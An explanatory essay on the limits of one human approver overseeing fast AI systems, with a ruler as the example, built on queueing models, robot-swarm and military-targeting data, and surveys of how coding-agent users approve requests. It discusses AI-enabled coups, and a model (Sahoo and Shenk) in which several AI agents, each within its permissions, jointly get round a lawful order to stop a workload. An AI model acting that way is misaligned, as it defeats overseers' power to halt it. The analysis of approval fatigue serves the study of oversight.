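# One human approver and machine-speed AI: must a ruler give up real-time authority?

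## What is the single-approver bottleneck, and why would it limit a ruler?

The single-approver bottleneck is the limit on what a group of AI systems can do when one person must approve every consequential act. Here that person is a ruler, meaning whoever holds final authority over a state or its armed forces, elected or not. Suppose a ruler has replaced most of a government with AI systems and has instructed all of them to get approval first. The first request is to freeze the accounts of a company suspected of moving money abroad. Behind it are requests to move an air-defence battery, cut a region off from the mobile network and dismiss a tax official. The ruler can read only one request at a time, so the battery stays where it is while the ruler reads about the company.

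Even loyal machines in working order can act faster than a ruler can approve their actions. Diomidis Spinellis, a software engineering researcher, writes in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* (2026) that delegating work to an AI agent resembles delegating it to a person in many respects. In both cases, the person delegating specifies the result, grants no more authority than the job needs, checks the output and stays accountable. But an agent can make thousands of changes before a person would complete one. Burak Oktenli, writing in 2026 for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes battlefield agents that make hundreds of small, linked decisions a minute. Few of these would interest a head of state, so the size of the problem depends on how many the ruler insists on seeing.

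### Rule without other people

The bottleneck matters because AI may remove rulers' need for other people. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study from the research institute Forethought of how one person or a small group could use AI to seize a state. They observe that even dictators rely on others to stay in power. Soldiers supply the force, civil servants carry out the policies and a broad workforce produces the wealth. All of these people can refuse, and their reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has often held rulers back. Advanced AI would make it feasible to replace them with systems loyal to a single person. After a coup, the new ruler could replace even close allies.

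*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also argues that dictators currently need other people and that AI could remove that need. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) notes that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security apparatus. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson adds that a power-grabber can rarely be brazen, because he needs supporters and they want an ideology or a justification to rally behind.

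The three authors were writing about AI systems far more capable than those of April 2025. They estimate that by 2030 AI companies could be able to run millions or billions of copies, if each copy used computation as efficiently as a human brain does. The copies would work around the clock, and in one day a system might do a month's thinking, or even a year's. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* makes the boldest version of the claim, that with enough computing power "a single person could control a virtual or literal army of AI agents".

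### The sceptical reply

Officials make decisions as well as carry out orders. Aghion and Tirole (1997) remark in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* that the president of a country really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions. Ministers, colonels and clerks make the rest. If the ruler dismisses them, someone or something else must make those decisions.

A ruler who dismisses everyone and still wants to approve what happens is the only approver. The ruler can approve slowly and leave the AI systems idle much of the time, approve blindly so that the approval changes nothing, or let something else decide. Buying more AI makes the choice harder, because each new copy can add requests without giving the ruler more attention to review them.

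The underlying limit is what management researchers call the span of control, the number of subordinates one manager can direct. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies the idea to AI, where the limit is how many agents a human expert can oversee reliably, without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. Whatever that number is, it is finite, and Davidson's argument involves millions of AI copies.

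A ruler who reviews requests one at a time will also miss some of the connections between them. Davidson told AXRP that it is a simplification to imagine robot soldiers replacing human soldiers one for one. He expects hundreds of different AI systems, running hundreds of different pieces of equipment and interacting in complicated ways. Oktenli's Modern War Institute article describes how steps that each look permissible (move here, scan that, open this) can cause harm as a sequence. A ruler could therefore approve every step without recognizing the plan they form.

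This reply is right that a ruler's attention is limited, but it doesn't show that the ruler must delegate to humans who could refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar claimed that the ruler would no longer need other people's cooperation, not that the ruler would check each act. A ruler can delegate by giving a general order and leaving loyal machines to work out the details. Nor do they count on the bottleneck to keep humans in the chain of command. In an appendix to their Forethought report, they suggest putting lower-level officers in charge of small groups of autonomous weapons, so that a general could command a large group only through human subordinates. They offer this as a safeguard for someone to design in, which would be unnecessary if limited attention were enough to produce it.

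So the reply applies most strongly to a ruler who wants both to do without people and to approve everything personally. How much such a ruler has to give up depends on what takes over the approving and how much power it gains as a result.

### Consent, exception and the clock

Under *approval by consent*, nothing happens until the human says yes. Engineers also call this having a human in the loop. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an agent's plan exceeds a risk threshold, a human approver receives a summary, and the agent waits for the approver to explicitly accept or reject the plan. Passing a decision up to a human like this is called *escalation*.

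Under *management by exception*, also called having a human on the loop, the system acts unless the human stops it. For example, a patrol drone might change course after thirty seconds unless its operator objects.

If the approver falls behind, work waits under approval by consent but continues under approval by exception. In the Modern War Institute article, Oktenli says the latter can create an "authority vacuum", in which the system finishes an action before anyone could have intervened and the commander answers for a decision that he or she never made. For high-stakes actions, Oktenli would have the system pause for a fixed time and abort if no authorisation arrives. This is approval by consent with a deadline, which protects the ruler's say but means that some actions never happen.

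*Approval latency* is the time between a request and its answer. *Throughput* is the number of decisions an approver completes in a given time. A ruler who spends three minutes on each decision completes twenty an hour, but a request that arrives at 9:00 may wait thirty-seven minutes behind others and get its answer at 9:40, a latency of forty minutes. Organisations that deploy AI agents have begun to treat both as things to measure. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking approvals per hour and the age of the approval queue, and setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. When the load exceeds that maximum, the organisation should slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. A ruler who insists on being the sole approver can use only the first two options.

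*Tempo* is how fast a force or organisation decides and acts relative to its opponent. An army that moves its guns every hour has a slower tempo than an enemy that can find and strike them in forty minutes. The same delay can therefore be ruinous in one matter and harmless in another, such as the tax official's dismissal, which can probably wait until the afternoon.

### Formal and real authority

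Aghion and Tirole distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over what is decided. A human approver can keep the first and lose the second. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that if a bank's policy requires human approval for an AI agent's actions but the approvals are pro forma, the agent has more autonomy than the policy says.

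In Aghion and Tirole's model, that happens without anyone disobeying. A superior and a subordinate must choose one project from several, or none, and at first neither knows what the projects are worth. With some effort, the superior learns their values with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the superior learns them, he or she picks the project he or she likes best. If only the subordinate does, the superior accepts the subordinate's proposal, because choosing unaided might bring a serious loss. If neither does, they choose no project. The subordinate's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, although the superior could have overruled it.

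A ruler and an AI system can fill those roles. If the ruler has time to understand one request in ten (*E* = 0.1) and the system understands nine in ten (*e* = 0.9), the ruler still approves every order that goes out but makes the real choice in 10% of cases. The system makes it in 81%, and nothing happens in the remaining 9%.

*Rubber-stamping*, approving without enough scrutiny for the approval to change the outcome, is in this model the best an uninformed superior can do. It need not be laziness. What it costs depends on how far the two parties want the same things. Let *B* be the superior's gain from his or her own favourite project, and α the fraction of *B* that the superior can expect from the subordinate's favourite. Before subtracting the cost of effort, the superior expects

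*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α × *B*.

With the numbers above, that comes to 0.91*B* if the ruler and the system want exactly the same thing (α = 1), and about 0.51*B* if α is one half. What this ruler gets depends mostly on the system's aims and very little on the ruler's own reading. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority to subordinates, and a lone approver of fast machines is likely to face a lot of both. They also find that, in a sense, the best-run organisations always operate under overload, so some loss of real authority does not by itself show that a government is badly organised.

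### What "ceding authority" can mean

The phrase covers three different losses. A ruler might not decide a case in real time, might be unable to reverse the decision afterwards, or might be unable to take back the power to make such decisions.

A ruler can give up deciding in real time and still keep the power to correct decisions and stop later ones. Suppose an AI system freezes a suspicious transfer at two in the morning under a rule that the ruler approved last year. Later that morning, the ruler reads about it, releases the money and repeals the rule to prevent further freezes under it.

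If the decision were an air strike instead of the frozen transfer, the ruler could not undo it, even after approving it in person, though he or she could still withdraw permission for the next strike. Whether a decision can be reversed depends mostly on the act and hardly at all on who approved it. This is why Oktenli, in the Modern War Institute article, would let a system gather sensor data on its own but would require a human to authorise a strike that risks irreversible harm. A ruler who reviews the system once a week can still repeal a rule, but by then the system may have carried out a hundred irreversible acts under it.

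Whether a ruler can take power back depends on how he or she gave it away. Aghion and Tirole distinguish a superior who can always overrule a subordinate from one who has given the subordinate an irrevocable right to make a particular decision. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, doubt that irrevocable grants exist inside organisations. They argue that the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top. The boss can only promise informally not to interfere, and that promise lasts as long as both sides gain more from keeping it than from breaking it. The argument fits an autocrat especially well, since courts are unlikely to hold an autocrat to a grant of power, whereas courts and statutes may bind an elected leader.

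A ruler can also keep the legal right to recall a power but lose the practical means to do so. In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) model this failure with five AI agents that run parts of a military computing system. The government has lawfully ordered one workload to stop, and no single agent can get round the order from the starting position. But the scheduling agent can classify the workload as critical and create a standby copy that the order does not cover, and the agent responsible for keeping services running can then restart it. Each agent acts within its permissions. Of the 31 possible combinations of agents, 10 can defeat the stop. Sahoo and Shenk worked this out by hand for one invented design, so the result shows what a set of permissions allows but doesn't measure how often real agents would do it. A ruler who delegates widely therefore has a reason to keep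 some way of enforcing a recall that does not depend on the systems losing the power.

### What can stand in for the ruler

If the ruler does not approve each act, approval has to come from somewhere else. One source is a *standing rule*, an instruction fixed in advance that a machine applies without asking again, such as the one that froze the transfer. Another is a *human deputy*, a person who approves in the ruler's name, such as a defence minister who clears strikes overnight. A third is an *AI deputy*, an AI system that approves, refuses or filters requests in the ruler's name and perhaps refers one in a thousand to the ruler.

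Governments can use standing rules for most cases and people for the rest. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and sending irreversible or novel ones to human reviewers. A ruler can also hand over authority conditionally, for example by letting a general act only if no answer comes from the capital within ten minutes. This is a *pre-delegation*, permission given in advance in case the leader cannot decide in time.

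## How many decisions can one person approve before a backlog forms?

How much a ruler has to hand over to rules or deputies depends on how many requests one person can get through. Suppose each request takes two minutes to read, consider and answer. A ruler who never pauses completes thirty an hour. If only twenty-four arrive each hour, they bring 48 minutes of work and fill 80% of the ruler's time. This share is the *utilization*, usually written ρ (the Greek letter rho):

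ρ = requests per minute × minutes per review = 0.4 × 2 = 0.8.

A single human approver fits what queueing theorists call a single-server queue, in which arriving requests wait until the one server is free. Nehme and Cummings (2007) point out in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* that people can switch rapidly between tasks but can solve only one complex task at a time, so demanding tasks line up.

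If thirty-three requests arrive each hour, answering them takes 66 minutes. After a ten-hour day the ruler has answered 300 and left 30, which is an hour's work. If every day is the same, the backlog reaches 300 at the end of the tenth day, and a new request then waits a full working day. The backlog keeps growing as long as the load stays above 100%.

At a load of exactly 100%, the backlog tends to grow because real requests arrive unevenly. The ruler could keep up if a request came exactly every two minutes and every review took exactly two minutes. But if four requests arrive together, three have to wait, and if none arrives for six minutes, the ruler sits idle and can't save that time for the next rush. A full load leaves no spare time to make up the loss. With random arrivals and widely varying review times, the backlog would average about 20 requests at the end of one ten-hour day and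 about 40 after four such days.

### Waiting below full load

Below 100% the backlog stops growing, but it can still be long. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, study offices where AI produces work quickly and people have to check it. They calculate the waiting time with a standard result, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula. For a single approver who is always at work, it is

average wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + *c*²) / 2 × *m*.

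Here *m* is the average review time, and *c*² measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by *m*²). The wait runs from a request's arrival to the start of its review, so the approval latency is the wait plus the review time. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of one another.

The first factor, ρ / (1 − ρ), measures congestion. The approver's spare time is 1 − ρ, and a backlog can shrink only during spare time. At 50% load the factor is 1, at 90% it is 9 and at 99% it is 99. If review times vary exponentially, with many short reviews and a few long ones, *c*² equals 1 and the second factor drops out. Two-minute reviews then give these waits:

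| Utilization | Requests an hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 2 minutes |
| 80% | 24 | 8 minutes |
| 90% | 27 | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 28.5 | 38 minutes |
| 99% | 29.7 | 198 minutes |

Increasing the approver's load from 90% to 99% adds fewer than three requests an hour but raises the average wait from 18 minutes to more than three hours. Some requests wait much longer than average. At 80% load, about one in 25 waits more than half an hour.

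The second factor, (1 + *c*²) / 2, measures variability in review times. If every review took exactly two minutes, this factor would be one half, and the wait at 90% load would be 9 minutes instead of 18. If nine requests in ten took one minute and the tenth took eleven, the average would still be two minutes, but the wait at 90% load would rise to 29 minutes. The eleven-minute reviews would take up 55% of the ruler's working time, so a new request would often arrive during one.

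Irregular arrivals also lengthen the wait. Bartolucci and Vivo adapt the formula to bursts using the Kingman approximation, which replaces the 1 in (1 + *c*²) with a measure of how irregular the arrivals are. This measure is 1 for random arrivals. In a crisis, when one event sets off requests from many systems at once, it might be 5, and the 18-minute wait would become 54 minutes with no change in the number of requests.

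The third factor is the average review time, which affects the wait both directly and through utilization. If a ruler at 90% utilization cuts the average review from two minutes to one, utilization drops to 45% and the average wait falls from 18 minutes to 49 seconds. This creates a strong incentive to rush, which helps explain why scrutiny tends to suffer when requests pile up.

Hasty approvals can also create more work later. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore measure the attention a task uses as its review time plus any time later spent correcting errors the review missed. Suppose a two-minute review misses an error in 5% of cases, a one-minute review does so in 15%, and each error later takes the ruler twenty minutes to correct. On average, a request then takes three minutes with the two-minute review and four with the one-minute review. At eighteen requests an hour, the ruler is busy 90%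 of the time with two-minute reviews, but one-minute reviews create 72 minutes of work every hour, so a backlog grows.

Using AI to help with the reading does not necessarily shorten the queue either. Suppose AI summaries let the ruler finish 99 requests in 100 in one minute, but the hundredth summary is misleading and takes a further fifty minutes to correct. The average review drops from 2 minutes to 1.5. For a ruler who was busy 50% of the time before using AI, the average wait rises from 2 minutes to 5.4, because the rare long corrections hold up every request behind them. For a ruler who was busy 95% of the time, it falls from 38 minutes to 22, because at that load the minutes saved on ordinary requests matter more. Bartolucci and Vivo call this gap between the speed of the average task and the delay in the whole system the *variance wedge*. They conclude that AI relieves an overloaded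 approver only if it handles enough of the tasks and if checking its work and repairing its mistakes together take less human time than doing the task unaided.

### One ruler and a million actions

A ruler working a ten-hour day has time for 300 two-minute reviews. Keeping waits to about eight minutes means staying near 80% load, which allows 240. If the AI systems take a million actions a day, the ruler can review about one in 4,200. Reviewing all of one day's actions would take more than 33,000 hours, or about nine years of ten-hour days. The 999,760 actions left over each day have to go ahead without the ruler's review or not happen at all.

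Even 240 requests may be too many. Ten hours of reviewing is already generous for someone who also has to meet ministers and give speeches. Nehme and Cummings note that an operator who switches between different kinds of task loses time adjusting to the new one. A ruler who turns from an air-defence battery to a tax official's dismissal has to recall a different set of facts. If that takes thirty seconds, each request takes two and a half minutes instead of two, and 240 requests fill all ten hours instead of a comfortable 80% of them.

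The machines also carry on working while the ruler sleeps. A ruler who reviews for ten hours is absent for fourteen. A request has a 14-in-24 chance of arriving during the absence, and if it does, it waits seven hours on average for the ruler to return. Across all requests, the absence alone adds

14/24 × 7 hours ≈ 4.1 hours

to the average wait. The pile that builds up overnight adds more. If 240 requests arrive evenly round the clock, the ruler finds 140 of them in the morning. New ones come in at ten an hour, so a ruler who answers in order of arrival needs seven hours to clear the pile. The average wait over the whole day is then about six hours, although on paper the ruler is only 80% busy.

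Taking urgent requests first shortens their waits but lengthens the others. In the earlier example, the ruler is always at work and 90% busy, and requests wait an average of 18 minutes. If one request in nine is urgent and goes to the front, urgent requests wait an average of two minutes and the rest wait twenty. The overall average is still 18. Someone or something must also decide which requests are urgent, and a ruler who does this personally has to look at every request first.

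### How many robots can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers have put a similar limit into a formula. They call the number of robots that one person can control effectively the *fan-out*. As Nehme and Cummings explain, Olsen and Wood proposed in 2003 that

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

*Neglect time* is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long the operator needs to keep it on course. If a drone can fly alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one operator can handle ten drones, a number called the *fan-out*. The operator spends one minute on the first drone and the next nine minutes on the other nine.

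Each of those drones takes up a tenth of the operator's time, so ten of them take up all of it. Fan-out is therefore the number of robots at which utilization reaches 1. With a fixed number of robots, the queue can't grow forever, because a robot that is already waiting makes no new requests. Instead, robots circle or stand still until the operator gets to them.

Nehme and Cummings object that the formula describes a perfect operator. Robots would have to need help one at a time and get it at once, and the operator would have to turn immediately to whichever robot needed it and never sit idle while one was waiting. They set out a revision, which Cummings and colleagues had proposed, that adds the time robots spend waiting:

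fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + queue waits + awareness waits) + 1.

Queue waits occur when several robots need help at about the same time. Awareness waits occur when the operator hasn't noticed that a robot needs help. A further kind of waiting, such as a drone circling while the operator plans its new route, is already part of the interaction time. If the drone in the example loses half a minute to queues and a minute and a half to inattention, the fan-out falls from ten to four:

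9 / (1 + 0.5 + 1.5) + 1 = 4.

Management by exception, in which the system acts unless the operator vetoes it, shortens the queue but still depends on the operator's attention. An operator who hasn't noticed that a drone is off course won't intervene, however few requests are waiting. A ruler who stops approving each decision and keeps only a veto will have fewer decisions waiting but must watch for the ones to block.

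In studies, one person has controlled a modest number of robots. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, cite studies that range from two or three operators for one robot to one operator for twelve to sixteen robots, and the high end depends on robots that do much of their own steering and navigation. They also ran an experiment in which novices searched simulated buildings for bombs with six robots available. An operator could send a robot to a chosen point and leave it to find its own way there, but the robots couldn't locate a bomb without help, so most people steered by hand once they got close. In counts taken every thirty seconds over twenty minutes, people working alone were actively controlling an average of 3.47 of the six robots.

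In a harder version, the operators also had eight mine-sweeping robots, which could search an area on their own once someone had marked it out. Three quarters of the people who worked alone rated themselves unsuccessful or somewhat unsuccessful. They lacked the attention to use the machines well. Whetten and colleagues then simulated teams of operators on a computer, and the results suggested that operators may do better when they work below their maximum capacity, as the queueing formula also implies.

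### A hundred robots and one commander

The US military's research agency, DARPA, has put far more than sixteen machines under one person. Its OFFSET programme ran six field exercises with swarms of small ground robots and drones in mock towns that the military uses for training. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concludes that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

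Two trained commanders took turns, and whoever was on shift directed the swarm alone. The commander had no direct view of the robots and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a tabletop model, with a symbol for each machine. The missions had three phases: gathering information across the town, using it to locate a high-value target, and securing that target. Printed tags stood in for civilians, hostile fighters, explosives and pieces of intelligence.

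The commander seldom directed individual robots. Before each mission, the team wrote a plan in several phases and could test it in simulation. During the mission, the commander launched all or part of the plan, or called for a tactic such as surveying the outside of a building. Software then chose robots that were close enough and had the right cameras. The robots planned their own routes and could swap places when a battery ran low. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to an American football quarterback, who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it. Adams says nobody could drive that many vehicles one by one.

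An operator who chooses plays has to keep track of groups rather than individual robots. The interface grouped robots by the tactic they were carrying out, and one view shows six sub-swarms setting off on a mission. Six is well below the twelve to sixteen units that operators had managed before. The operator's workload depends more on how many groups need attention, and how often, than on how many robots each group contains.

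To see whether even this was too much, the team put sensors on the commanders and used an algorithm to estimate their mental, visual, auditory, speech and physical workload from the readings. It classed 3.2% of the 12,181 usable estimates as overload. Adams says the commanders crossed the overload threshold frequently, but only for a few minutes at a time, and completed their missions, often in difficult temperatures and wind.

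This is good evidence that one person can direct a hundred robots, but much weaker evidence that one person can approve what they all do. It also comes from only two people, both specially trained and using a system that the researchers' own team had built. When a robot's camera recognised a tag, the software looked it up in a table and triggered the response listed there. The table was a standing rule, so the commander did not have to decide how to respond to each kind of tag. It also made the brief overloads easier to manage, because robots that already had a tactic could carry on while the commander caught up. If every robot had needed approval before acting, much of the swarm would have stood still during those overloads.

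Adams expects civilian operators to want similar ratios and says delivery drones make business sense at scale only if one person is responsible for very large numbers of them.

### Targets per hour

Military targeting comes closer to the ruler's problem, because a person must approve or reject each target. The best-documented case is the Maven Smart System, software that the US military uses to find targets and organise strikes on them. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, computer-vision models search drone and satellite images and draw a yellow box round each possible target. A user then checks what the software has found, compares the weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack from the same screen.

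The most quoted figure about Maven comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell with about 20 staff. The 2003 cell, which had a reputation as the most efficient in US military history, had more than 2,000. Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and watched one of the development exercises.

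Others have repeated the comparison but added little. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the agency that ran the Maven programme, gave the same numbers in a speech (Whitworth, 2025, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). CSIS quotes Probasco's passage and places the result in the exercises of 2023 and 2024, while Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) date it to 2022 in *Beyond Targeting*. The comparison is also between a series of exercises, in which units fired at practice targets, and a staff that was fighting a war.

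Even at face value, a hundredfold cut in staff doesn't mean that one person can now judge a hundred times as many targets. Most of the 2003 staff's effort probably went into work that came before the judgement. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, as saying that before such software his people spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software took over all the collecting, the same people would have about 33 times as long for analysis. But that gain comes before the approver's yes or no, and by itself it sends the approver more requests.

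The reported gain is much smaller for the decision itself. In a 2024 report by the journalist Katrina Manson, one senior targeting officer estimated that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target with Maven and two minutes without it, and two minutes is also the length of the ruler's reviews above. This is one officer's estimate of his own speed, so it gives only a rough size for the gain. It also doesn't show how much of the time saved came from better displays and how much from less thought. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's later book, quotes an officer who used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe the quick rhythm of agreeing with the algorithm.

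The supply of targets may have grown faster than the officer's approval rate. CSIS cites an anonymous official in Manson's book who said that language models had made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Together that would be a fiftyfold increase, while the officer's rate rose by a factor of 2.7. The two estimates come from different people and may not measure the same thing. If they are roughly right, an approver who kept up comfortably before Maven would now be far past 100% load.

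The number of targets in a real war has at times been small enough for one person to review. Kraus writes that in 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to pass Ukraine the locations of possible Russian targets, 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. At two minutes each, 267 reviews take just under nine hours, so a single approver working a ten-hour day could have finished them at 89% utilization if the targets didn't all arrive at once. Reviewing the more than 1,000 targets that US forces struck in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran would have taken more than 33 hours.

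Probasco reports that army leaders want units to make a thousand good decisions an hour, counting targets they dismiss as well as targets they choose. Whitworth repeated the goal in 2025. One person would have 3.6 seconds for each decision. At the officer's rate of 80 an hour, a thousand decisions would take thirteen people working without pause, or sixteen if each stayed near 80% load to prevent long queues. A cell of 20 could manage that if most of its members only made decisions, but a ruler who insists on approving every target can't divide the work this way.

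### Deciding less about each machine

One person can direct a very large number of machines, but only by deciding less about each one. The Maven officer spent less time on each target, and the OFFSET commanders gave one order to many robots. A ruler could try both methods, but the second lets one person direct many more machines.

At the officer's pace of 45 seconds per decision, the ruler could review 800 decisions in a ten-hour day, or 640 at 80% load. The lower figure is 0.064% of a million daily actions, up from 0.024%. Five-second reviews would raise the share to about 0.6%, but they would leave the ruler barely enough time to read a sentence.

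Approving actions in groups avoids this limit. If each of the ruler's 240 two-minute approvals covered a plan of about 4,200 actions, the ruler would approve all one million actions. That would leave about 0.03 seconds per action, so in practice the ruler would be judging the plan as a whole. For example, the ruler might approve a campaign against money laundering in a border province, and the machines would work out which accounts to freeze, on what evidence and in what order. How much power the ruler keeps would depend on how much the plan specifies and on whether the ruler finds out in time when the machines depart from it.

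## What happens to the quality of approval when requests outrun attention?

An approver who falls behind can let the backlog grow or spend less time on each request. Speeding up is usually easier, because a delay causes complaints at once, while a careless approval may never come to light. A general waiting for permission to move an air-defence battery will ask about it within the hour, but nobody will complain that the ruler approved the move after reading only the first line of the request unless the old position comes under attack. Hurrying is also very effective at shortening the queue, as the waiting-time formula shows.

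An approver who keeps speeding up eventually rubber-stamps requests. Some approvers decide that a request isn't worth reading closely, while others mean to read closely but have stopped taking anything in by the two-hundredth request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention *approval fatigue*.

### Reading less to save time

Skimming can be a sensible response to a long queue. Bartolucci and Vivo work out how much checking is worthwhile for a reviewer who has other work waiting. The reviewer glances at what an AI system has produced and estimates the chance that it contains an error. Further reading lowers that chance, quickly at first and then more slowly, but it also delays everything else in the queue. The reviewer should therefore stop when another minute would cost more in delay than it would save in errors. That happens when the remaining chance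 of an error falls to

π* = θ / (κ × *K*).

Here θ is the cost of a minute of the reviewer's time, κ measures how quickly reading removes errors, and *K* is the loss if an error gets through. If the estimated chance of an error starts below π*, the reviewer doesn't check at all.

Suppose each minute of reading halves the remaining chance of an error, and on a quiet day it is worth the ruler's time to read until that chance is 1%. A request with a 16% chance of error gets four minutes, and one with an 8% chance gets three. Then a crisis fills the queue and makes each minute of the ruler's time ten times as valuable, so the cutoff rises to 10%. The ruler now reads the first request for about forty seconds and approves the second without reading it.

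This can happen even when the queue isn't overloaded. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's worked examples, risky outputs become more common while the total number of outputs stays the same. Risky outputs take longer to check, so the queue grows and each minute of checking delays more outputs. The cutoff rises from about 11% to 33%, although the reviewer is busy only 62% of the time, up from 50%.

A coup plot or a border clash would probably bring a ruler both more requests and riskier ones. Mistakes might also do more harm in a crisis, which would push the cutoff back down. If the loss from an error and the cost of time both rose tenfold, the ruler in the first example should still read until the chance of error was 1%. But reviews would then take as long as before, and the backlog would grow.

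The model also assumes that a reviewer can judge the risk fairly well at a glance. A ruler who reads only a summary may not be able to, especially if the system making the request wrote the summary.

### A simulated reviewer who tires

Turan (2026) models fatigue instead in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. Software gives a risk score to each of 125 actions an AI agent might take, such as deleting files or changing a live website. Actions with low scores go ahead, and the software escalates the rest to a simulated human reviewer. Turan judged 83 of the 125 dangerous enough to need a human's approval or be blocked outright.

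The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a fixed number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, the chance of catching one drops by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 50, the reviewer has a 50% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 75th review and a 20% chance from the 90th on.

If the software escalates too little, dangerous actions go ahead without any human seeing them. If it escalates everything, harmless requests use up attention that the dangerous ones need. Safety therefore improves at first as the software escalates more, and then gets worse:

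| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The simulation assumes a fatigue curve, as Turan states, and this assumption produces the result. If the reviewer never tired, escalating everything would be safest. The percentages also depend on a small set of deliberately hard cases, which the software scored poorly. The simulation does show that a ruler who tires in roughly this way would be safer exempting some actions than ordering every AI system to ask first, but something else would have to pick out the actions to exempt.

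### What users of coding agents do

Some of the best data on real approvers come from coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Until August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code, one of the most widely used, asked the user by default before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93% of these requests in an earlier count by Anthropic, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so these rates don't prove that users were careless.

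Anthropic therefore ran a test in which the right answer was known. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests.

The decline supports Turan's assumption that reviewers get worse as requests add up. But Turan also assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything, while about five in six of Anthropic's testers missed the danger even early on, so rest alone would not have fixed the problem. The testers may have been less careful than they would be at work, since they were in a practice environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the result to justify a new default, in which software grants most permissions automatically.

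Many users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to something closer to intervening when there is a problem. That interpretation is reasonable, but users can interrupt only when they notice that something is wrong.

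Users' accounts suggest that much of the skimming is deliberate. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered questions about how they handle permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim and 21% said they approve by default (some gave more than one answer). About a third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". But 77% of the respondents said they check more carefully when a request is to write, delete or gain extra privileges, much as Bartolucci and Vivo's reviewer would.

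Knowing the risks doesn't seem to be enough to make people review requests carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% versus 43%). The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they might need to do because heavy users could both hear about more problems and click through more requests.

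The same survey gives little reason to expect that high stakes make approvers careful. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. Developers who gave their agents more independence also tended to look less closely at the requests they still received. A ruler who delegates routine work to concentrate on the rest may therefore not review the rest any more closely.

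### Twenty seconds per target

Israeli intelligence officers have described approving people as targets at a similar pace. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six of them for *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation published by +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said that Lavender, an AI system, rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group and had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, and one said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

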